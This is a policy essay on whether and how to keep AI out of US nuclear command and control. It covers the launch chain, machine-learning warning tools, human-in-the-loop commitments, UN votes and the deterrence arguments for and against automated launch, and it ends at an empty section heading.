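# Keeping AI out of US nuclear command and control, and what it does to the credibility of US deterrence

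## Nuclear command and control, the place of AI in it, and what makes a threat credible

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, procedures and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to its forces. Much of the American NC3 system dates from the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, and a Congressional Budget Office figure of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising them from 2025 through 2034.

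That modernisation has raised the question of how much artificial intelligence to use in nuclear command and control. The US government says that a human will always decide on nuclear use, and some people want to keep AI out of other parts of the system too. Others worry that such limits could weaken deterrence, which works by convincing an adversary that an attack would bring a response it could not accept. Whether they are right depends on how the system works, where it already uses software, and what leads an adversary to believe a threat.

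### From detection to launch

Satellites would probably detect an attack first. Those of the Space-Based Infrared System, in high orbits, detect the heat of a rising missile. Ground radars then pick up the missiles in flight. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the short routes over the pole, while those in Massachusetts and California look for missiles fired from submarines. Coverage to the south is thinner. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the United States closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia.

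The next step is attack assessment. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines the sensor data and helps staff judge whether an attack on North America, or on US assets or allies, is under way. It relies on dual phenomenology, the principle that two independent sources using different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, should agree. One faulty satellite should not be enough to produce a confident report of an attack. The Pentagon issued guidance to this effect after false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

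If the warning holds up, officers hold a series of secure conferences. In the early ones they assess the data, and in later ones they bring in the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces. The officers describe the attack and lay out the president's options.

The president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, he can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. A military aide nearby carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these or, if time allows, ask STRATCOM to draw up an alternative. He then proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". Officers may question whether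 an order is lawful, but the Congressional Research Service expects such questions to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

Once the president has identified himself, his order goes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. Staff there turn it into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code, and send it simultaneously by satellite, ultra-high-frequency radio, and E-6B aircraft that trail long wire antennas. The aircraft matter most for submarines, which can receive their very low frequency signals through seawater without surfacing. The crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must act together at each critical point, so no single officer can launch.

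The next steps differ by weapon. Crews of land-based missiles can fire quickly, and nobody can recall a missile once it is launched. Submarine crews prepare to launch while staying hidden, and their boats are the hardest part of the force to destroy and to communicate with. Bombers are slower, but commanders can send them up early and recall them. Most of the weapons carry permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent arming without an authenticated code.

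The chain has backups in case an attack destroys the command centres on the ground. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can serve as a flying headquarters for the president and the secretary of defense. The E-6B can itself send launch commands to land-based missiles, and a senior officer aboard the airborne command post can direct nuclear operations if the ground centres are destroyed. The procedures for passing authority to that officer are classified.

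A missile launched from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about half that time. Detection, assessment, the conference and sending orders all take up some of this time. Some analysts estimate that this would leave the president less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

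The ten-minute deadline applies only to launch under attack, which means firing after warning of an incoming strike and before it lands. A president can also wait and order retaliation hours later if the command links still work, since submarines at sea will probably survive and bombers may have left their bases. Nor does the deadline apply if the United States uses nuclear weapons first, an option it has never renounced. Arguments for AI based on the short decision time are therefore mostly about launch under attack, and their strength depends on how much deterrence needs that option.

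### The always/never requirement

Leaders want nuclear weapons that *always* work when the proper authority orders their use and *never* go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this problem, which shapes this whole chain, the always/never dilemma. Hays calls the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

Both demands are reasonable, but they conflict. A lock on a warhead makes theft or mutiny less dangerous, but it also adds a code that has to get through during a war. An airborne officer who can direct a launch makes it harder for an enemy to prevent one by destroying Washington, but he is also one more person who could, in principle, launch by mistake. Designers have to choose how much of one kind of safety to give up for the other, and the right choice in peacetime may be wrong an hour into a crisis.

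Hays suggests that AI software that checks authentication and spots anomalies could strengthen both kinds of control. He also warns that software that is corrupted or fed false data could damage them, and that faster processing may remove delays that the designers of permissive action links built in to leave time for human oversight.

### Rule-based automation and machine learning

Computers have been part of this system since the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network used large ones to process radar data and guide interceptors. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, whose construction began in 1957, filtered cluttered radar returns automatically because human operators could not do it unaided. By the 1970s the Defense Support Program's satellites were picking out the infrared signatures of missiles from the background. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026), a briefing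 from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes today's early warning as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and people interpreting the results.

Most of this older automation is rule-based. An engineer writes a test, for example that an object above a certain speed on a certain kind of path counts as a possible missile, and the computer applies it. In machine learning, engineers instead give a program many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit them. Nobody writes the resulting test by hand, and with a large model it may be impossible to state in words.

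In 2024, Agahi recounts, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. A programmer could write rules using the same three features. The learned version may distinguish missiles from other objects more precisely, but its accuracy depends on whether its training examples resemble what the sensors detect when it is in use.

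This makes testing harder, because a reviewer can read a rule and work out which inputs would trigger it, whereas a learned model has to be tested on a great many cases, and an important one may be missing. This is a practical problem for NC3 because central parts, such as the infrared satellites, must be formally certified to perform exactly as intended, even under attack. The directives that govern certification are classified. Hays considers it an open question how the process would apply to machine-learning tools that combine sensor data or support decisions.

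"AI in nuclear command and control" can mean quite different things. Below, it means machine learning and comparable modern methods, unless the older automation is named. Hardly anyone proposes banning all automation, which would remove software that early warning has depended on for more than sixty years.

### What officials want from AI, and how far it has gone

American officers have spoken fairly openly about how they want to use AI. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports on an Air & Space Forces Association symposium where Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command put the speed of data processing first. He also wanted AI to route messages. In a war, orders might travel by many paths, some of them compromised by an enemy, and he argued that a human operator could not tell which was fastest and safest. Colonel Ryan Rose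 of the Space Force spoke of software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, and of analysing data for signs of cyber threats.

These jobs support the chain without affecting the president's choice. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, described a use closer to that choice. He said that the command was developing "human-led decision support tools", and that if a president asked for an option that was not ready, he would like to answer in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours. At present the president can ask for an alternative to the prepared plans only if time permits, and in a ten-minute decision it would not. Faster planning could widen his choice, but it would also leave less time for anyone to examine how the software had arrived at the new option.

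There is little public information about which uses of AI are already in place. In a March 2025 statement to the Senate, Cotton described opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that most adoption was still to come. In January 2026 Hays wrote that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said in an interview with War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some progress continued in NC3 cybersecurity.

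Other signs from 2026 point to more activity at the edges:

- **Maintenance.** The Air Force wanted one AI interface for the upkeep of its Minuteman III missiles, as TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported in August. The data are scattered across some 60 disconnected systems.
- **Warning.** The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to identify threats, according to Agahi. An announced plan is some distance from a tool in service.
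- **Planning.** Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads STRATCOM, told the trade outlet DefenseScoop that his staff increasingly used AI to speed up planning. The interview, which circulates in Spanish as Formosa Deportiva's *Comandos de combate generando planes de guerra más rápido y antes*, mostly concerns the routing and management of assets, so it is weak evidence about nuclear strike plans.

Outside observers are more alarmed by the trend. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with the former White House arms-control official Pranay Vaddi, describes AI as "starting to creep into" command and early warning. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* infers from contracts and commanders' remarks that AI is on its way into systems that try to predict a launch. The inference may be right, but a contract does not show whether the product the Pentagon bought is used for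 nuclear warning or in an unrelated intelligence office. Nobody outside the government can say with confidence which machine-learning tools now run inside NC3, or how much officers rely on their output.

The United States has no known automated launch system, meaning one that could release nuclear weapons without a further human decision once it was switched on. Cotton said that STRATCOM had nothing like the computer that nearly starts a war in the film *WarGames*, and never would. The Soviet Union came closer to automated launch with Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead. A ban on automated launch would therefore forbid something the United States is not known to have, while a ban on AI in warning or planning would stop work that officials say they want.

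### What credibility is

A threat's credibility is how likely its target thinks the other side is to carry it out. American officers may be certain that their forces would respond, but their certainty deters leaders in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang only if those leaders also think a response is likely enough.

The belief has two parts, the ability to retaliate and the will to do so. A rough piece of arithmetic shows how they combine. Suppose that an adversary expects to gain *G* from an attack and to lose *L* if the United States retaliates, and that it puts the chance of retaliation at *p*. If it simply weighs gains against losses, the threat deters when

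*p* × *L* > *G*.

The chance *p* is the product *a* × *w*, where *a* is the adversary's estimate of the chance that enough American weapons and command links would survive and work, and *w* is its estimate of the chance that, if they did, someone would give the order and others would obey it. If, for illustration, *a* is 0.9 and *w* is 0.5, then *p* is 0.45. Better communications that raised *a* to 0.99 would lift *p* only to about 0.5, because doubts about American will would still hold it down. If the values were reversed, better communications would raise *p* far more than any show of resolve.

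Real leaders do not calculate like this, and nobody can measure *a* or *w*, but the distinction is useful because different uses of AI affect different parts of it. Message routing and cyber defence affect ability. An automated launch system would affect both ability and will, since it would remove the human who might decline to act. The distinction also helps in assessing claims that a limit on AI weakens deterrence, because one can ask whether the limit is supposed to lower ability or will, and whether that one was in doubt to begin with.

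Credibility also depends on the threat. Extended deterrence, the threat to use nuclear weapons in defence of an ally such as Japan or a NATO member, requires a different kind of will from retaliation for a massive nuclear attack on American cities, because the president would be inviting an attack on his own country for the ally's sake. An adversary could reasonably believe that the US would retaliate for an attack on its cities but doubt that it would use nuclear weapons to defend an ally, even though the same submarines and radio links support both threats.

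Because *p* is the adversary's own estimate, a change inside American NC3 alters it only if the adversary learns of the change and draws the expected conclusion. Foreign governments can watch exercises and read congressional testimony, but they presumably cannot inspect the software that sorts radar returns. The United States also deliberately does not publish whether it would launch on warning or wait until after the first explosions, which Hays explains as an attempt to discourage anyone from planning around the answer. A public statement about AI could therefore change credibility even if the systems stayed the same, and a secret improvement in warning software might save a president from a terrible mistake without affecting credibility.

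## What removing or constraining AI can mean, and what the United States has promised

Keeping AI out of nuclear command can mean anything from banning machines that can fire missiles to banning machine-learning software in every part of the system. Five possible limits cover most of that range. Official texts and their critics often use "human in the loop" for several of these limits at once, so each needs its own name.

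### Five limits, from narrow to broad

A *launch ban* forbids automated launch. As far as anyone outside the government knows, it would change nothing in today's chain. The United States would give up the option of later adopting a machine that could fire on its own after an attack had killed the leadership. The ban would still allow a dead hand in which surviving officers inherit the authority to launch, because a person would make the decision.

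A *human-decision rule* requires a positive human decision for every use of a nuclear weapon. The rule excludes a machine that fires unless an officer stops it, because the officer could cause a launch by doing nothing. It also requires a new human decision if software picks new targets after the president's first order. American procedure, as publicly described, already satisfies the rule because the president gives the order and two-person crews carry it out.

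An *advice ban* stops AI from generating or recommending strike options. STRATCOM would lose the faster drafting of new options that General Cotton wanted, but would keep its book of prepared plans. It can be unclear whether a program generates options. One that calculates a bomber's fuel does not, but one that compares a hundred routes through enemy air defences and shows the planner three arguably does.

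A *warning ban* removes machine learning from warning and attack assessment. Satellites and radars would keep their rule-based filters, and officers would still judge the results. The Space Force would give up machine-learning software like Northrop Grumman's tool for reducing false missile tracks. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) gives a reason for such a ban. There is little real data on nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train a warning algorithm largely on simulated ones. The algorithm might learn patterns that exist only in the simulations and mistake a conventional strike or a single demonstration explosion for the start of an all-out attack.

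A *full ban* removes machine learning from all of NC3. Besides everything above, the military would lose the message-routing and cyber-defence tools that Air Force and Space Force officers have asked for. The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, comes close to this position. It urges Congress to ensure that modernised systems do the jobs of the old ones without "extraneous new software functions", because it worries that complexity itself creates unpredictable failures.

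A government could adopt one of these limits without the others. It could ban learned software in warning, where a false alarm might start a war, and still let planners use it to draft options. It could also adopt only the launch ban and use AI everywhere else.

The two broadest limits are hard to apply in practice because NC3 has no clear boundary. The Pentagon is linking its conventional command networks under a plan called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, and the Arms Control Association notes that integration with NC3, "where appropriate", is one of the plan's main lines of effort. Those networks are supposed to give commanders AI software that processes battlefield data. An officer assessing a possible nuclear attack could therefore receive information that AI had already sorted, even if the warning system contained no AI. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024)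 quotes General Cotton calling for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Countries also define NC3 differently, so two governments could agree to a full ban and mean different things by it. According to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the term in China refers primarily to software and applications for command and control, while the American definition includes a much larger set of infrastructure.

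### How much "human in the loop" requires

A human is in the loop if nothing launches until a person decides to launch, and on the loop if a person supervises an otherwise automatic process and can stop it. Engineers have used the phrase "human in the loop" since at least 1965, when a review for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the phrase no longer works. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, writes mainly about conventional targeting, but two of his complaints apply at least as well to nuclear weapons.

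Whether a human is in the loop depends on which process the loop covers. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only monitors, and so is on the loop, if the process is managing the distance to the next vehicle. The nuclear equivalent would be a president who switches on an automated launch system during a crisis and then dies in an attack. A human made the decision if the loop covers the whole crisis, but not if it covers only the launch. The human-decision rule avoids this ambiguity only if "every use" means each launch, when it happens.

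The other complaint about "human in the loop" is that it sets no standard for how well the person must understand the decision. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on counts as a human in the loop. DiNapoli describes the Army's Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system, a gun that tracks incoming shells and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. An operator has to certify the target, but has so little time that some critics consider the human out of the loop altogether.

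In a nuclear version, an officer might have ten seconds to veto a launch. This would break the human-decision rule whatever the officer did, because the launch would go ahead if the officer did nothing. If the officer instead had ten seconds to approve a launch, and nothing happened without approval, the arrangement would satisfy the rule, but the officer would have no more time to think. The change would still matter a good deal, because an officer who was confused, absent or dead would no longer cause a nuclear strike. But it could not provide judgement. Peter Asaro, a New School professor whom DiNapoli cites, would call a lethal decision legitimate only if it were made by a trained and well-informed person who is accountable for the outcome and has enough time to deliberate. A president with under ten minutes might not meet the last condition even with no AI involved.

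A harder case is a president who approves the only option that software gives him. The launch ban and the human-decision rule both allow this because he can say no, but the advice ban forbids it. The president still decides whether to strike, but he never sees the alternatives the software discarded in choosing how. Human planners also narrow his options today when they write the book of prepared plans, but he can ask a planner why a smaller strike is missing and expect an answer from someone who considered it. With software, he would only be ratifying its choice unless an officer had checked its work, knew what it had rejected and could show him the prepared plans alongside it. With such an officer, the case would look much more like current practice.

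Su and colleagues show that governments have worked out these details more fully for conventional weapons. A 2024 United Nations report summarising states' views on autonomous weapons listed things that operators should be able to do: exercise judgement, limit the kinds of target and the duration of an operation, change the mission, and interrupt or shut down the system. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than a human in the loop. Su and colleagues point out that this is a weaker standard than the Pentagon sets for nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because someone has to decide what level of judgement is appropriate.

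The design of the systems people use also matters, and a rule about the last human in the chain does not cover it. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Humans were in the loop throughout, and the Navy blamed the crew. As DiNapoli recounts, accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

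### What the executive branch has promised

The most important American commitment is a sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. It commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

The word "executing" covers the steps from the president's order to the missile, so the sentence includes both the launch ban and the human-decision rule. "Informing" extends the requirement to the earlier steps of warning, assessment and drafting options. The sentence requires a person at those steps but does not exclude AI. A learned filter would comply if an officer reads its output and can question it. Software that drafts a strike option for a staff officer to check would also comply, but software that sent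 its only option straight to the president probably would not. Much depends on which actions are "critical", and Su and colleagues found that no government had fully spelled this out. The review states one administration's policy, which a later administration can replace.

The United States, Britain and France put nearly the same wording into a joint working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paper gave the promise an international audience but did not make it a treaty obligation.

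The United States tried, less successfully, to spread the principle to other countries through its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines it wanted them to endorse. Sources disagree about whether the declaration covers nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association describes it as recommending humans in the loop for all nuclear decisions, but Su and colleagues report that the November 2023 version left out the sentence on nuclear weapons. Their account is more convincing because it explains the omission. Officials from countries without nuclear weapons worried that a promise of human control might make a human decision to use them seem legitimate. The final declaration therefore adds nothing to American nuclear commitments.

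In October 2024 the White House turned the posture review's promise into an instruction to federal agencies. Its Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security prohibits them from using AI intended to remove a human in the loop from those same critical actions. The instruction has more practical force than a declaration because agencies have to follow it while it stands, but a president can withdraw it. It also might not apply if officers gradually stopped questioning a warning tool, because nobody would have intended to remove them. DiNapoli, writing in 2026, still treats the framework as US policy, but his source for this is the 2024 document itself.

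The best-known promise came a few weeks later, on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower than the posture review because it covers only the decision, not the actions that inform it. A president who approved the only option a machine offered would therefore comply. The statement clearly excludes a machine that launches with no human involved, but it is debatable whether it excludes the officer with a ten-second veto, because a veto is a kind of control. The statement is political and has no definitions or provision for inspections, and Saltini and Pan doubt that there is any simple way to verify such promises.

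### What Congress has done

A statute would be harder for a president to abandon. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This puts something close to the human-decision rule into law, but it is a statement of policy that guides officials without forbidding any particular system. Its human-action principle also applies only to carrying out a decision, not to the advice behind it.

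The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced in 2023, was a stronger proposal. It would have backed the launch ban with a spending prohibition, barring the use of federal money for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Critics of rubber-stamping could have cited the word "meaningful" in their arguments. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Neither text would stop STRATCOM from using AI to plan strikes or the Space Force from using it to filter radar tracks.

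### The UN votes and the Trump administration

Votes at the United Nations are some of the clearest public evidence of where the second Trump administration stands, but they are easy to misread. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

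The demand covers the systems as a whole, so it is broader than the Biden–Xi statement. But it bans no use of AI short of an autonomous decision, and it assumes that some states will put AI into these systems. General Assembly resolutions of this sort are not binding, however they are worded.

The United Nations resolution received 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia and Britain. Every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

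A government can accept human control of nuclear weapons and still refuse to let the General Assembly supervise how it runs its nuclear forces, so the US vote against the resolution does not mean Washington had dropped the principle. France and Britain also voted no, and the resolution mentions their long-standing policy of keeping human control. India, another nuclear-armed state, told a UN disarmament debate in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports.

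Related American votes at the UN fit this reading. In 2024 the United States co-sponsored *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, a broader General Assembly resolution on military AI. A year later, under a new president, it was one of only five countries to vote against a similar text. In its explanation, quoted in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), the United States warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". In February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against a UN scientific panel on AI, and an American diplomat objected that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (AP, 2026).

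These explanations concern general AI governance, and the administration may have had further reasons for opposing the nuclear text. Its vote neither repealed nor renewed the 2022 wording. Officers' public statements, such as General Cotton's insistence on "human-led" tools, are consistent with the launch ban and the human-decision rule. It is less certain, in late 2026, that the administration considers itself committed to the broader promise about actions that *inform* a decision, which is the one that bears on AI in warning and planning.

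In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), a critic of the administration who writes for the Arms Control Association's journal, considers the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone to account. He wants the major nuclear-armed states to make a formal and ideally binding commitment to effective human control, and military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations. Such reports could show which tools a promise applies to, which better wording alone cannot do.

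### A ceiling on accidental launches

A promise to keep a human in the loop prescribes a safety feature. Saltini and Pan, researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, would also have governments agree to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below a fixed number, such as one in ten million a year. This rule would set the result and allow any mixture of people and machines that achieves it.

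The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. The commission explains the approach with the example of a skydiver's parachute. A rule would require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet, and the manufacturer could choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

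To estimate the risk, an analyst draws an event tree, which starts from something going wrong and branches at each safeguard that might catch it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a warning program reports a missile attack that does not exist once every ten years. Other sensors fail to correct the report one time in 1,000, officers who check the source data miss the error one time in 100, and a president who receives the report orders a launch one time in ten. The yearly risk is

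0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million, right at the proposed ceiling. If the officers came to trust the program and missed one false report in ten, the risk would rise to one in a million. A human would be in the loop in both cases, which is why Saltini and Pan say that the phrase can create a false sense of security.

However, multiplying the figures in this way assumes that each already accounts for the failures before it. If one piece of corrupted data fooled both the other sensors and the officers, treating their error rates as independent could put the estimate off by orders of magnitude. Nor can anyone observe a command system for long enough to confirm a rate of one in ten million years. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that human and organisational failures are hard to quantify and that the exercise may prove infeasible. They argue that even this outcome would be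 useful, because it would reveal how inadequate promises of human control are. That conclusion seems premature, because the outcome would show that nobody knows how large the remaining risk is, and a human decision might still be reducing it.

Their ceiling also covers only one kind of failure. A command system that could never launch anything would meet it but deter nobody. A government that relies on nuclear retaliation would need a second ceiling, on the chance that a genuine order is never given or never gets through.

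## Whether a threat is weaker when a human can still refuse to carry it out

Leaders threaten nuclear retaliation in order to prevent an attack. Once an attack has come, the threat has failed, and carrying it out will not bring back anyone who has died. An adversary can work this out in advance and may wonder whether the president would go through with it. This is the commitment problem, and it leads to an argument against promising human control:

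1. A leader whose country has suffered a nuclear attack gains nothing by retaliating.
2. The adversary knows this, and may doubt the threat enough to attack.
3. A machine that launches without a further human decision cannot have second thoughts, so it removes the doubt.
4. A government that promises to keep a human in control therefore gives up credibility it could have had.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) develop a current version of the argument in *Delegating Destruction* and test it in experiments on British legislators and members of the public. They call automated launch extremely dangerous and do not recommend it, but they worry that some government will adopt it because it works.

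The argument applies only to the launch ban and the human-decision rule, because a ban on using AI in warning or in drafting strike options does not change the president's freedom to refuse.

### Ways of binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition) that, as a rule, one must threaten that one *will* act, and then arrange matters so that one would have to, or would clearly want to. Carrying out a strategic threat usually hurts both sides, so a leader who says only that he *may* act admits that he still has a choice, and the opponent can guess that he will spare himself. Schelling's example was the American troops in Western Europe, whose acknowledged purpose as a "trip wire" was to convince Soviet leaders that a war in Europe would involve the United States whether or not Washington wanted that at the time.

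*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a threat believable. They can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by making it politically damaging to back down later, since people at home may punish a leader who makes a public threat and then does nothing. Fearon's earlier paper, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), models a crisis in which these "audience costs" grow as a public confrontation goes on, making retreat harder.

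In Fearon's account, a leader can still back down if he accepts the consequences. With a fully automated launch system he could not, so Schwartz and Horowitz regard it as a more literal way of tying one's hands. They compare it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, only the other can swerve. Delegating authority to officers or putting missiles on alert makes it harder to back down, but somebody still has to decide to launch.

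In 1960, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a device buried deep underground and connected to a computer with hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the device would automatically destroy all human life. Kahn wrote that, apart from dangers such as coding errors, this would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent to a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would be ordering the death of his own population (reprinted in Air Force Magazine as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, 2014).

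Kahn then rejected the doomsday machine. A Hudson Institute summary says he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine is about as frightening and inexorable as possible, but nobody can control it. If deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and, Kahn added, do so "too automatically". He thought most decision-makers would rather run a large risk of surprise attack, or even surrender, than buy one.

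Kahn objected to the Doomsday Machine partly because of its destructive power, not only because a computer would trigger it. He considered it unacceptable even under reliable human control, because it would give a few individuals power over every life on earth. An automated American launch system would presumably fire existing missiles at the attacker. That is closer to what he called the Homicide Pact Machine, in which the two sides automatically destroy each other if deterrence fails. He thought this had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form. Kahn therefore supports the claim that automation makes retaliation more certain, but he did not think that certainty alone made a good deterrent.

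### What a president would do after an attack

McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'*, dispute the commitment problem's assumption that a leader whose country is in ruins would coolly compare costs and benefits. They argue that the desire for revenge evolved because it deterred attackers when humans lived in small groups of hunter-gatherers. Chimpanzees and bonobos also retaliate, which suggests that the tendency is at least five to seven million years old. People enjoy striking back, and expecting that pleasure distorts how they weigh the costs.

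McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi distinguish revenge from tit-for-tat retaliation, which can be cold, calculating and proportionate. Someone seeking revenge wants the other side to suffer, whether or not this will prevent future attacks. That makes the threat hard to dismiss, because an adversary cannot count on the victim to see that retaliation is pointless. Almost everyone recognises the urge for revenge in themselves and expects it in others. They conclude that this makes a seemingly irrational second strike credible.

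The evidence that a desire for revenge would lead a president to retaliate is indirect. It comes from research on primates and ordinary human conflict, and no leader has ever had to decide whether to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. A president might be in shock, or might feel revulsion at killing millions more civilians. But an adversary has to decide whether to attack before it can see how the president reacts. To count on the commitment problem to prevent retaliation, it would need to be very confident that this particular president would either feel no desire for revenge or resist it.

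There are also less emotional reasons to retaliate. Unless the enemy had fired everything, a counterforce strike might destroy some of the weapons it was holding back. After an all-out attack, the president would also have little left to lose, because the enemy would already have done its worst. Anger, duty or a standing war plan might then be enough to make him retaliate. None of this applies when American cities are still intact, as they might be after an attack on an ally, because retaliation could lead to the cities' destruction.

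The prediction that a leader would not retaliate because he would gain nothing by it is doubtful, at least after a massive attack on the United States. It is more plausible after a lesser attack or an attack on another country.

### How much doubt a threat can survive

Suppose that the adversary does doubt the threat. It matters how much. Since a threat deters when *p* × *L* > *G*, it works once the chance of retaliation, as the adversary sees it, exceeds the gain from attacking divided by the loss from retaliation:

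*p* > *G* / *L*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an adversary would gain 10 from a nuclear attack on the American homeland and lose 1,000 if the United States retaliated. It should then expect a net loss from attacking if the chance of retaliation is above 10/1,000, or 1%. An adversary that puts the chance at 90% expects to lose 900 to gain 10. If automated launch raised the chance to 99%, the expected loss would be 990. The adversary has no reason to attack in either case, so the extra certainty doesn't change its decision.

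The attacker would hold back even if it were 95% sure that the president would refuse to retaliate. With a 90% chance that enough weapons and command links survive, and a 5% chance that someone gives the order and others obey, the chance of retaliation is 4.5%, more than four times the level needed to deter the attacker.

If the prize is instead worth 100, perhaps because the adversary has long wanted a neighbour's territory, the threshold rises to 10%. If the adversary had put the chance of the threat being carried out at 5%, raising that estimate to 15% would then prevent a war.

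Schelling derived the same condition in different symbols. He set the adversary's gain at 1 and its payoff after retaliation at −*X*, and found that the threat works if the chance of retaliation exceeds 1/(1 + *X*). This is again *G*/*L*, because the adversary gains 1 without retaliation, and its extra loss from retaliation is 1 + *X*.

Schelling also gave a reason not to make the chance of retaliation much higher than the threshold. A threat that succeeds does little harm, because nobody has to carry it out, but a threat can fail if the adversary misreads it or wants different things than expected. It can also be carried out by accident. Schelling remarked that a dog that threatens to bite trespassers may bite some people who do not trespass. He assumed for simplicity that the risk of accident rises in proportion to the chance of carrying out the threat. On that assumption, certain retaliation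 has nearly seven times the accident risk of retaliation with a 15% chance. In the example above it deters no better, so the best threat in his model is only just above the threshold.

Real thresholds are uncertain, which weakens this result. Schelling pointed out that burglars vary, so a higher chance of arrest and conviction deters more of them. A more certain nuclear threat might likewise deter some adversary whom a less certain one would not. But raising the chance of retaliation from 90% to 99% makes a difference only if the adversary values the gain at more than nine-tenths of the loss. A ruler who expects his enemies to kill him within days might be in this position, because he has little left to lose. If he has less to lose than he hopes to gain, even certain retaliation will not stop him. Automation would therefore help against a narrow class of desperate leaders, while adding a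 risk of accident with every adversary.

### Retaliation that nobody can be sure of

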